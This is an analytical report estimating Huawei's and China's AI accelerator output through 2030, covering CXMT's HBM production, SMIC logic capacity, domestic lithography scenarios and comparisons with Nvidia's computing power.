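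Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT used only 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will use about 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 55,000 at the end of 2027. Epoch AI allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished accelerator. Accelerators completed in 2026 therefore use wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026, about 100,000 in all if production grew steadily. If each wafer holds 500 HBM dies, the supply for Huawei works out like this:

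1. 100,000 wafers contain 50 million dies, or enough for 6.25 million stacks of eight.
2. At an overall yield of 20–30%, CXMT gets 1.25 to 1.9 million working stacks.
3. Huawei receives 75% of them, by Epoch's assumption, and uses four in each Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 with HBM.
4. After packaging losses, Huawei has 190,000 to 280,000 accelerators.

Epoch's own model gives 240,000, including a small contribution from XMC, another Chinese memory maker. Epoch also estimates that smuggled HBM will supply 80,000 more in 2026. This makes the upper limit about 360,000, as in the table above.

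HBM uses far more wafers than logic does. At a 25% HBM yield, one 950DT requires about a third of a DRAM wafer but only 4–7% of a logic wafer. If CXMT matched SK Hynix's 70% yield, the same wafers would produce almost three times as many HBM stacks.

CXMT could also assign more wafers to HBM, but it has a strong commercial reason not to. Ordinary DRAM earns higher margins and yields more than three times as much memory per wafer, according to Wang and colleagues. CXMT's operating margin was about 70% in the first quarter of 2026, almost entirely from ordinary DRAM, and its prospectus for a stock market listing doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues still expect the government to push the company toward HBM.

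Wccftech's *China's Largest Memory Manufacturer CXMT Plans to Allocate a Large Chunk* cites a Korean newspaper report that CXMT plans to use 20% of its production, or about 60,000 wafers, for HBM3. That is twice what Wang and colleagues expect at the end of 2026 and slightly more than they expect a year later. The plan could be real but still come too late to affect supply in 2026.

### Huawei's own memory

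Huawei has responded to the shortage by splitting the Ascend 950 into two products that use the same logic dies. The 950DT has HBM and can move 4 terabytes of data a second. The 950PR, which reached mass production first, moves 1.6 terabytes a second, half as much as the older 910C. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory resembles LPDDR, the DRAM used in phones, which CXMT already makes in large quantities.

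The 950PR suits prefill, the stage in which a language model reads the prompt. In prefill, the model can process many words at once and does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches. The chip's slow memory is a much greater handicap in decode, the stage in which the model writes its answer, because the model produces one word or word fragment at a time and has to read its weights from memory again for each.

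Huawei has evidently found a use for slower memory in its 950PR chips. But the objection Patel and colleagues raised in 2025, that such memory is unsuitable for leading language models, still applies to a data center that has only 950PRs.

Huawei is also designing its own HBM. It plans to present the design at a chip conference in February 2027, according to the Japanese technology site すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026). Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT can catch up in bandwidth by abandoning the industry's standard interface. A faster interface would give each stack more bandwidth but wouldn't increase the number of stacks, because CXMT or another factory would still have to make the DRAM dies and assemble them.

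### How many accelerators Huawei makes

In its announcements, Huawei has disclosed more about its plans than its output. In September 2026 its rotating chairman said the company would launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). Huawei also admitted that supply can't keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

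Outside estimates vary by a factor of four for 2025 alone:

| Source | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 | – | – |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 with Chinese HBM only | – |
| Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025, middle case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
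| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | – |

The American Enterprise Institute's estimate of 800,000 for 2025 matches those of Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis. These estimates aren't fully independent, because Epoch takes several inputs from SemiAnalysis. The Commerce Department may have counted only accelerators with Chinese-made dies, which would explain its much lower number.

The Council on Foreign Relations attributes another low estimate for 2025, 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, to SemiAnalysis, but it seems to have the wrong year. Patel and colleagues predicted 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026, after the foreign HBM had run out, and said the 200,000 reported for 2025 was far too low.

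According to Particle.news, a 2025 Bloomberg report gave Huawei's 2026 target as up to 1.6 million dies and also mentioned about 600,000 910Cs. At two dies each, 1.6 million dies would make at most 800,000 accelerators. The Wall Street Journal has since reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million accelerators, according to Epoch AI. Those would take 3 million dies. If SMIC made all 3 million at the size of the 950's dies, it would need 43,000 to 86,000 wafers, or at most about 7,200 a month.

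Epoch AI reached the same total of 1.5 million by estimating each source of memory separately. The last column of the table shows the accelerators in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak arithmetic speed. A 950 counts as half an H100, and Epoch's total implies about 0.8 for a 910C.

| Accelerator | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower DRAM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
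| 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Patel and colleagues had predicted that Huawei would make fewer accelerators in 2026 than in 2025. Their estimate of what Chinese HBM could support was close to Epoch's. Most of the difference comes from the 950PR, which doesn't need HBM, and from a foreign stockpile that lasted longer than they expected.

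### Memory, logic or packaging?

The design of the 950PR is strong evidence that memory is the tightest limit in 2026, because Huawei would be unlikely to give most of its new accelerators slower memory if it could get enough HBM. China's requests during trade talks in 2025 also suggest this. According to Patel and colleagues, Beijing asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but not those on lithography machines or access to TSMC, though it may have asked only for what it thought it could get.

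Others, including the American Enterprise Institute, put more weight on logic chips. Liang and Li argue that SMIC's limited 7 nm-class capacity is a more immediate limit on China's AI chip companies than their design skills, though this leaves open whether memory is even scarcer. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the 950 has less processing power than its predecessor, the 910C, and suggests that SMIC may be struggling to make powerful chips in large numbers.

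SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising prices, according to James. The utilization figure covers the whole company, which mostly makes older chips. In November, SMIC said the AI chip supply chain would stay tight through 2027 (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*).

Logic could be the tighter limit for some products or companies. The 950PR doesn't use HBM, so its output depends on SMIC's wafers and the supply of ordinary DRAM. The 1.07 million 950s in Epoch's estimate need 3,200 to 6,400 wafers a month. In the low case above, with 5,000 wafers and a 25% yield, SMIC couldn't supply them all. SMIC may also have no wafers for a smaller designer that has secured HBM from abroad.

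Packaging is the least documented limit. China has large packaging companies, including JCET and Tongfu, that have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades. Epoch AI considers packaging a Chinese strength and models it as a 20% loss, not as a cap on output. But a single bad connection can waste two logic dies and four to eight stacks of HBM, and Notebookcheck describes the 910C as somewhat shoddily packaged and inefficient at shedding heat. The problem could grow with the Ascend 960, because Huawei plans to double performance without a finer process, which will require more silicon in each package.

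HBM will probably remain the tightest limit in 2027. Based on wafer estimates by Wang and colleagues, about 385,000 HBM wafers will be ready in time for that year's accelerators, almost four times as many as in 2026. If the yield stays at 25% and Huawei gets 70% of the output, as Epoch assumes, Huawei will have 4.2 million stacks, enough for about 840,000 accelerators with four stacks each or 420,000 with eight.

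SMIC could probably make enough logic silicon. If Huawei made 840,000 accelerators with HBM and 750,000 without it, each with twice as much logic silicon as a 950, it would need about 9,500 wafers a month at a 50% yield, or 19,000 at 25%. Even the higher figure is less than a quarter of the 80,000 wafers a month that Patel and colleagues expect SMIC to have. Logic would become a tighter limit than HBM if SMIC expanded much more slowly than they expect, or if CXMT's HBM yield rose quickly while SMIC's yields stayed low.

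### China's share of computing power

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, about four times Huawei's 1.5 million. The gap in computing power is larger because Nvidia's chips are much more powerful. Nvidia's total is equivalent to 23 million H100s, while Huawei's is equivalent to 880,000, or 3.8% of Nvidia's. Even at the end of Epoch's uncertainty range most favorable to Huawei, the figure is only 6%.

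The Council on Foreign Relations reached similar results by multiplying the number of chips by the processing performance in each company's published plans. For 2026, it puts Huawei's total at just under 3% of Nvidia's in its middle case and 4% in its high case. It expects these shares to fall to 1% and 2% in 2027. The decline may be smaller, because the Council assumed that the Ascend 960 would arrive at the end of 2027, and Huawei now plans to release the first version three quarters earlier.

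The American Enterprise Institute says that China produces 1–2% of "the capacity of the US-led chip ecosystem". It cites the figure from elsewhere and doesn't specify whether capacity means wafers, chips or computing power. In October 2025 the former White House official Chris McGuire compared factories and put Chinese 7 nm capacity at 1–4% of American capacity, according to TBPN Digest's *Former NSC Official Chris McGuire on the US-China Tech Freeze* (2025).

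The institute's range is plausible if it refers to computing power from chips made entirely in China. Without foreign HBM, Huawei's 2026 output would be 990,000 Ascend 950s, or about 500,000 H100-equivalents, which is 2.2% of Nvidia's output. The percentage would be lower relative to all US-led production, since Google, AMD and others also design AI chips, though including other Chinese designers would raise it. If the count also excludes the 950PR, which has slower memory, Huawei's output drops to about 0.5% of Nvidia's.

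How China's output compares with Nvidia's depends on the measure. Memory bandwidth matters more than peak arithmetic speed for generating text, and Epoch estimates that accelerators with Chinese HBM provide 1.4% of Nvidia's total bandwidth, almost three times their share of arithmetic speed. Accounting for software makes China's output look smaller. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, whereas its peak speed suggests about 80%. If all of Huawei's chips fell short by the same proportion, its 2026 output would equal about 660,000 H100s, or 2.9% of Nvidia's output.

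## How would domestic lithography change the supply of AI chips?

Domestic lithography machines will probably add few AI chips before 2030. China's existing scanners can already expose more AI wafers than its companies can turn into accelerators, mainly because they run short of memory first. The domestic machines are more valuable as insurance, because they could replace part of the capacity China would lose if ASML stopped selling and servicing its scanners. In the long run, the AI Futures Project expects domestic immersion DUV to increase the quantity of AI chips China makes and domestic EUV to improve their quality.

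### What 25 domestic machines could make

Aishengna's reported plan would put 25 immersion machines in Chinese factories by the end of 2027. Suppose each one works at half of the 275 wafers an hour that an ASML machine manages, and runs half the time:

25 machines × 137.5 wafers per hour × 8,760 hours × 0.5 = 15 million exposures a year

At 40 immersion exposures per wafer, that is enough for about 375,000 wafers. The figure of 40 assumes that dry machines print roughly half the layers of a 7 nm chip. If immersion machines print all 82 layers, the total falls to 184,000.

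After packaging losses, a wafer of Ascend 950 dies makes 14 finished accelerators if 25% of the dies work, or 28 if 50% do. In theory, 375,000 wafers a year would make 5 to 10 million accelerators, compared with the 1.5 million Huawei is making in 2026.

The actual contribution will be far smaller. The machines are built for 28 nm chips, and their overlay is probably too poor for the finest layers of a 7 nm chip. SMIC also has to share them with Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. If SMIC received a third of the 25 machines and put half of those on its advanced lines, only about four would work on 7 nm wafers.

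AI chips would then get only part of those wafers, and Huawei would have to share that part with other designers. One of them, Cambricon, wants to make 500,000 accelerators in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* reports that central and local governments help decide how much each designer gets, and that Huawei receives the most.

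Finally, more logic dies are of little use without high-bandwidth memory (HBM). No Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November 2026, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026).

### Printing the easier layers

A scanner that can't print a chip's finest layers can still print its coarser ones. Of the 82 exposures in the 7 nm example, 34 are for the finest layers and 48 are for coarser ones. If domestic machines handled half of the coarser exposures, each wafer would need 58 exposures on ASML machines instead of 82. The same ASML machines could then produce 41% more wafers.

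For example, 20 ASML machines, each making 1.2 million exposures a year (half the theoretical maximum), could complete 293,000 wafers a year on their own. If 17 domestic machines printed the easier layers, the total could rise to 414,000. The extra 121,000 wafers would carry enough logic for 1.7 to 3.4 million accelerators.

Domestic machines could also replace ASML's in factories that make 28 nm chips, and the owners could then move the ASML machines to advanced lines. At the speeds assumed here, freeing one ASML machine would take two domestic ones.

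Either arrangement increases the supply of AI chips only if scanner time is scarce, and at present it isn't. SMIC still has a reason to start testing domestic machines on easy layers early, because if it waited for a ban, it would lose years of production while it learned to use them.

### From delivery to finished chips

A scanner that arrives in December 2027 could begin regular work in early 2029 if installation takes three months and the factory needs two production runs of nearly five months each to approve it for easier layers. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend processor, whereas TSMC needs about three for similar processes. At SMIC's pace, the first accelerators made with the scanner would be ready in autumn 2029.

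Approval for critical layers could take six runs instead of two, which would delay the first accelerators until spring 2031. To contribute to accelerators finished by the end of 2030, a domestic scanner would have to arrive by about March 2029 if used for easier layers and by August 2027 if used for critical ones. Factories could approve later copies of a proven model more quickly, but the first model has to go through the whole process.

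### Four cases for 2030

The cases below are illustrations, not forecasts. They cover all Chinese chip designers and share these assumptions:

- An ASML immersion machine makes 1.2 million exposures a year and a domestic one makes 0.6 million.
- A logic wafer takes 82 immersion exposures. A DRAM wafer takes 20, which is a guess.
- Every accelerator resembles an Ascend 950 with HBM. It has two 400 mm² logic dies and four memory stacks, and does half as much arithmetic as an Nvidia H100.
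- CXMT increases its HBM production tenfold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, which Epoch AI considers reasonable. About 2.5 million wafers would then be ready in time for the accelerators of 2030.

If 25% of the HBM works, those wafers supply 8 million accelerators. If half of it works, they supply 16 million.

If China keeps receiving 40 to 80 new ASML machines a year, it would have 510 to 670 immersion machines by the end of 2030. Its advanced chipmaking capacity is harder to predict because sources disagree about its current level. Nikkei Asia's sources put it below 20,000 wafers a month, while Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated 45,000 for SMIC alone at the end of 2025. The SemiAnalysis figure looks high next to a UBS estimate, cited by Tom's Hardware, of 30,000 to 50,000 for all Chinese production at 22/28 nm and below.

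Forecasts for 2030 differ even more. Morgan Stanley expects 50,000 wafers a month at 12 nm and below, with yields of around 50%, according to a summary on the Vietnamese site index.vn. Nikkei Asia reports that China is aiming for 100,000 within one to two years, and that one source mentioned a target of another 500,000 by 2030.

If China reached 50,000 to 100,000 wafers a month and used half of them for AI, a 50% yield would give it enough logic dies for 8 to 17 million accelerators, about as many as the HBM could supply. In a SemiAnalysis scenario described by Tom's Hardware, Ascend chips likewise get half of SMIC's output. Scanners wouldn't limit production, because 82 ASML machines could expose 100,000 wafers a month.

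At the larger target of 600,000 wafers a month, China would need about 490 ASML machines for advanced logic alone, more than its entire current fleet.

**Foreign sales and servicing stop, and domestic DUV stays at 28 nm.** This case assumes that the cut-off comes in mid-2027. Of China's 270 ASML scanners capable of 7 nm production, 138 would be left in mid-2030 if a fifth of the remaining scanners failed each year, and 34 if half did, the two failure rates used earlier. Overlay would also drift, so this case assumes that only 25% of logic dies work.

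With 138 scanners, China could still make about 8 million accelerators. That would take 41 scanners for 50,000 logic wafers a month and 42 for HBM, leaving 55 for phones, cars and all other chips that need immersion DUV. With 34 scanners, split equally between logic and HBM and used for nothing else, it could make about 3.2 million. Scanners and spare parts would then limit production. About 28 domestic scanners printing easier layers for both logic and memory could raise the total to 4.5 million.

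**Domestic DUV reaches 7 nm.** This case keeps the same cut-off but adds 50 domestic machines that factories have approved for 7 nm chips by the start of 2030, which would be very early. If half were used for logic and half for HBM, the machines could support another 2.3 million accelerators, raising the total from 3.2 million to 5.5 million in the worse version of the cut-off. The total would stay near 8 million in the milder version because HBM yield was already the limit, and the domestic machines would mainly restore supplies to other chipmakers.

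The benefit would grow after 2030. The AI Futures Project thinks Chinese demand could exceed 100 machines a year. One hundred domestic machines would add about 61,000 wafers a month, so at 100 machines a year China would need about eight years to add the 500,000 wafers a month in the larger target. Faster machines would shorten that time. Chinese chipmakers would still need enough HBM, photoresist and inspection equipment, but ASML and the Dutch government could no longer stop them from expanding.

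**A domestic EUV machine prints chips in small volume.** Suppose one machine exposes 30 wafers an hour, runs half the time and prints 15 layers on each wafer:

30 × 8,760 × 0.5 ÷ 15 = 8,760 wafers a year

At a yield of 10% to 25%, this would make about 50,000 to 120,000 accelerators. The light source and mirrors would limit output first, followed by EUV resist and masks. The chips might be no denser than SMIC's best, because SMIC could build an N+4 process without EUV that would already match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process. EUV would save many processing steps at first, but it would produce clearly better chips only at finer nodes.

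| Case in 2030 | AI wafers a month | Accelerators a year | What limits output next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign machines keep arriving | 25,000–50,000 | 8–16 million | HBM, then logic yield |
| Cut-off, domestic DUV at 28 nm | 21,000–50,000 | 3–8 million | Scanners and spare parts |
| Cut-off, domestic DUV at 7 nm | 36,000–50,000 | 5.5–8 million | HBM, resist and inspection |
| One domestic EUV machine | 730 more | 0.05–0.12 million more | Light source, mirrors and EUV materials |

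The tenfold growth in HBM is the most optimistic assumption in the table. Epoch AI estimates that the accelerators Huawei could make with Chinese HBM in 2028 would equal only about 1 million H100s, or 2 million Ascend 950s.

Logic yields are uncertain too. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) judged SMIC's N+3 process unsuitable for data center chips, because these chips are much larger than phone chips and too many would be defective. Two months later, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) suggested that smaller dies joined by advanced packaging could reach reasonable yields. Huawei has taken this approach with the Ascend 950.

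### More chips in place of better ones

Without EUV, Huawei has to use more silicon and electricity to do the same work. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's B300 performs up to 13.5 quadrillion operations a second in a four-bit number format, compared with 2 quadrillion for an Ascend 950. Matching one B300 takes almost seven 950s. If each 950 drew half as much power as a B300, together they would use 3.4 times as much electricity. Epoch expects the gap in speed to grow to about 17.5 times in 2027. The electricity gap is likely to grow too, since Nvidia says its new Rubin generation does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous one.

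Huawei compensates for its slower chips by connecting far more of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, links 8,192 Ascend 950 chips on one fast network, compared with 72 chips in Nvidia's NVL72 rack. A full SuperPoD has about 17 times the peak arithmetic throughput of a rack of B300s, with 114 times as many chips.

All the chips in an NVL72 can exchange data at full speed simultaneously. Huawei can't build such a network for thousands of chips, so it arranges them in layers, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the system. Data going to a distant chip passes through shared links that may be congested. Huawei hasn't published how much data can pass between the two halves of the system, so outsiders can't tell how much of the system's peak speed is usable.

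These weaknesses matter most in training, when thousands of chips work on one model and must repeatedly exchange results. A slow link or a failed chip can hold up all the others. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 would have about 55 failures a day, and a cluster with the same total speed but almost seven times as many chips would have about 370. Software is another obstacle. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

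A country doesn't need a large share of the world's chips to train one model. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the number of chips a country can concentrate in one project matters more for training than its national total. It estimated that China had enough chips to match a leading American training run of about 100,000 chips, and possibly runs several times larger, but that runs in 2030 could need millions. To match the rated performance of 500,000 H100s, China would need about a million Ascend 950s, nearly all that Huawei is making in 2026.

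**Running** a model for many users is easier to divide. Each copy of the model can serve different people, so the copies don't have to communicate and can sit in separate data centers. Many large models also consist of "experts", parts that each handle only some of the text. Spreading the experts over a large SuperPoD leaves each chip with less to store and compute, and the messages between the chips are small. Memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed for running models, and Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend 950DT offers about as much memory bandwidth per dollar as the B300.

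Weaker chips are less of a handicap for running models than for training them, but a low national total is more of one, because the number of users a country can serve depends on all the chips it has. China could train a competitive model by concentrating its accelerators and then have too few left to offer the model widely. Domestic immersion machines would eventually help with this shortage, but they would help less with training, which depends more on the quality of each chip and its network.

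### The moving frontier

China's competitors continue to improve their technology while it tries to replace its existing machines. TSMC already makes 2 nm chips and plans a 1.6 nm process by 2028 and a 1.4 nm one by 2029. Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to remain about twice as dense as SMIC's throughout. Nvidia's Feynman chips, due in 2028, will reportedly stack two layers of logic, which would raise the density advantage to nearly four times. ASML's High NA machines should be in volume use by then, so even a successful Chinese copy of today's standard EUV machine would be a generation behind.

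This progress changes what limits China's supply of computing power. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory and gets 2.7 times as much arithmetic from each gigabyte, so it produces almost 200 times as much computing power. In 2028, Nvidia has only 11 times as much memory but gets nine times as much arithmetic from each gigabyte, so it still produces about 100 times as much computing power. Making more memory and more 7 nm chips would narrow only the memory gap.

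The next table compares the four cases with Nvidia's output. Epoch AI's median estimate of that output in 2028 is nearly 100 million H100-equivalents, four times as many as in 2026. The last column assumes that Nvidia's output only doubles over the following two years.

| Case in 2030 | H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's 2028 output | Share if Nvidia doubles by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign machines keep arriving | 4–8 million | 4–8% | 2–4% |
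| Cut-off, domestic DUV at 28 nm | 1.6–4 million | 1.6–4% | 0.8–2% |
| Cut-off, domestic DUV at 7 nm | 2.8–4 million | 2.8–4% | 1.4–2% |
| One domestic EUV machine | under 0.1 million more | under 0.1% more | under 0.05% more |

Huawei's share in 2026 is 3.8%, including chips with foreign memory. If Nvidia's output doubles, the relative gap stays about the same at best while China keeps importing lithography machines. If those imports are cut off, the relative gap widens, with or without domestic machines that can make 7 nm chips. Adding one EUV machine makes almost no difference. The absolute gap widens in every case, from about 22 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to more than 90 million.

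Epoch AI describes a more favorable scenario for China, in which its DRAM makers reach 2 million wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, assuming its 2030 chip is eight times as fast as the Ascend 950. SMIC's next process adds only about 20% to transistor density, so if most of the extra speed came from more silicon, Huawei would need roughly 60,000 to 90,000 logic wafers a month at a 50% yield. Morgan Stanley expects only 50,000 for the whole country. If memory production grows that quickly, logic will become the tighter limit, and China's ability to equip new logic factories will matter much more than it does now.

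### Imported, smuggled and rented chips

Before 2030, decisions about selling Nvidia chips to China could change the country's computing power more than domestic lithography does. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data center products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on October 25. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so that quarter's sales would provide more than a third as much computing power as Huawei's average quarterly output in 2026.

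*Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive said in November that the company was no longer shipping AI chips to China. He or she did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia left these sales out of its next forecast.

Chinese companies can also use foreign chips that never enter China. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent could each buy up to 100,000 H200s under American licenses, but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. The 200,000 chips would provide almost a quarter as much computing power as all the accelerators Huawei is making in 2026. Renting time in other companies' data centers abroad would add more, and neither method depends on Chinese factories.

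Smuggling is harder to measure. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) mentions an investigation of a firm over smuggled Nvidia chips but gives no quantity. Even a modest number would matter because each Nvidia chip is much faster than a Chinese one. For example, 100,000 smuggled B300s would have the same combined peak speed as 675,000 Ascend 950s.

Smuggled memory could also greatly increase Huawei's output. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it could get from Chinese suppliers in 2028, its output would rise from about 1 million to 11 million H100-equivalents, still only 11% of Nvidia's. The memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

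These sources of computing power are large but unreliable. Washington can withdraw a license, Beijing can restrict purchases to protect its own chipmakers, and foreign data centers have to obey local laws. The Washington think tank IFP concludes that restricting chip exports does most to preserve the American lead in the short term, and that stopping China from expanding its own chipmaking does most in the long term. The dates support this distinction, since a license can bring tens of thousands of chips to China within months, while a domestic scanner delivered at the end of 2027 would help make its first accelerators in late 2029 at the earliest. IFP recommends banning all exports of immersion DUV machines to China.
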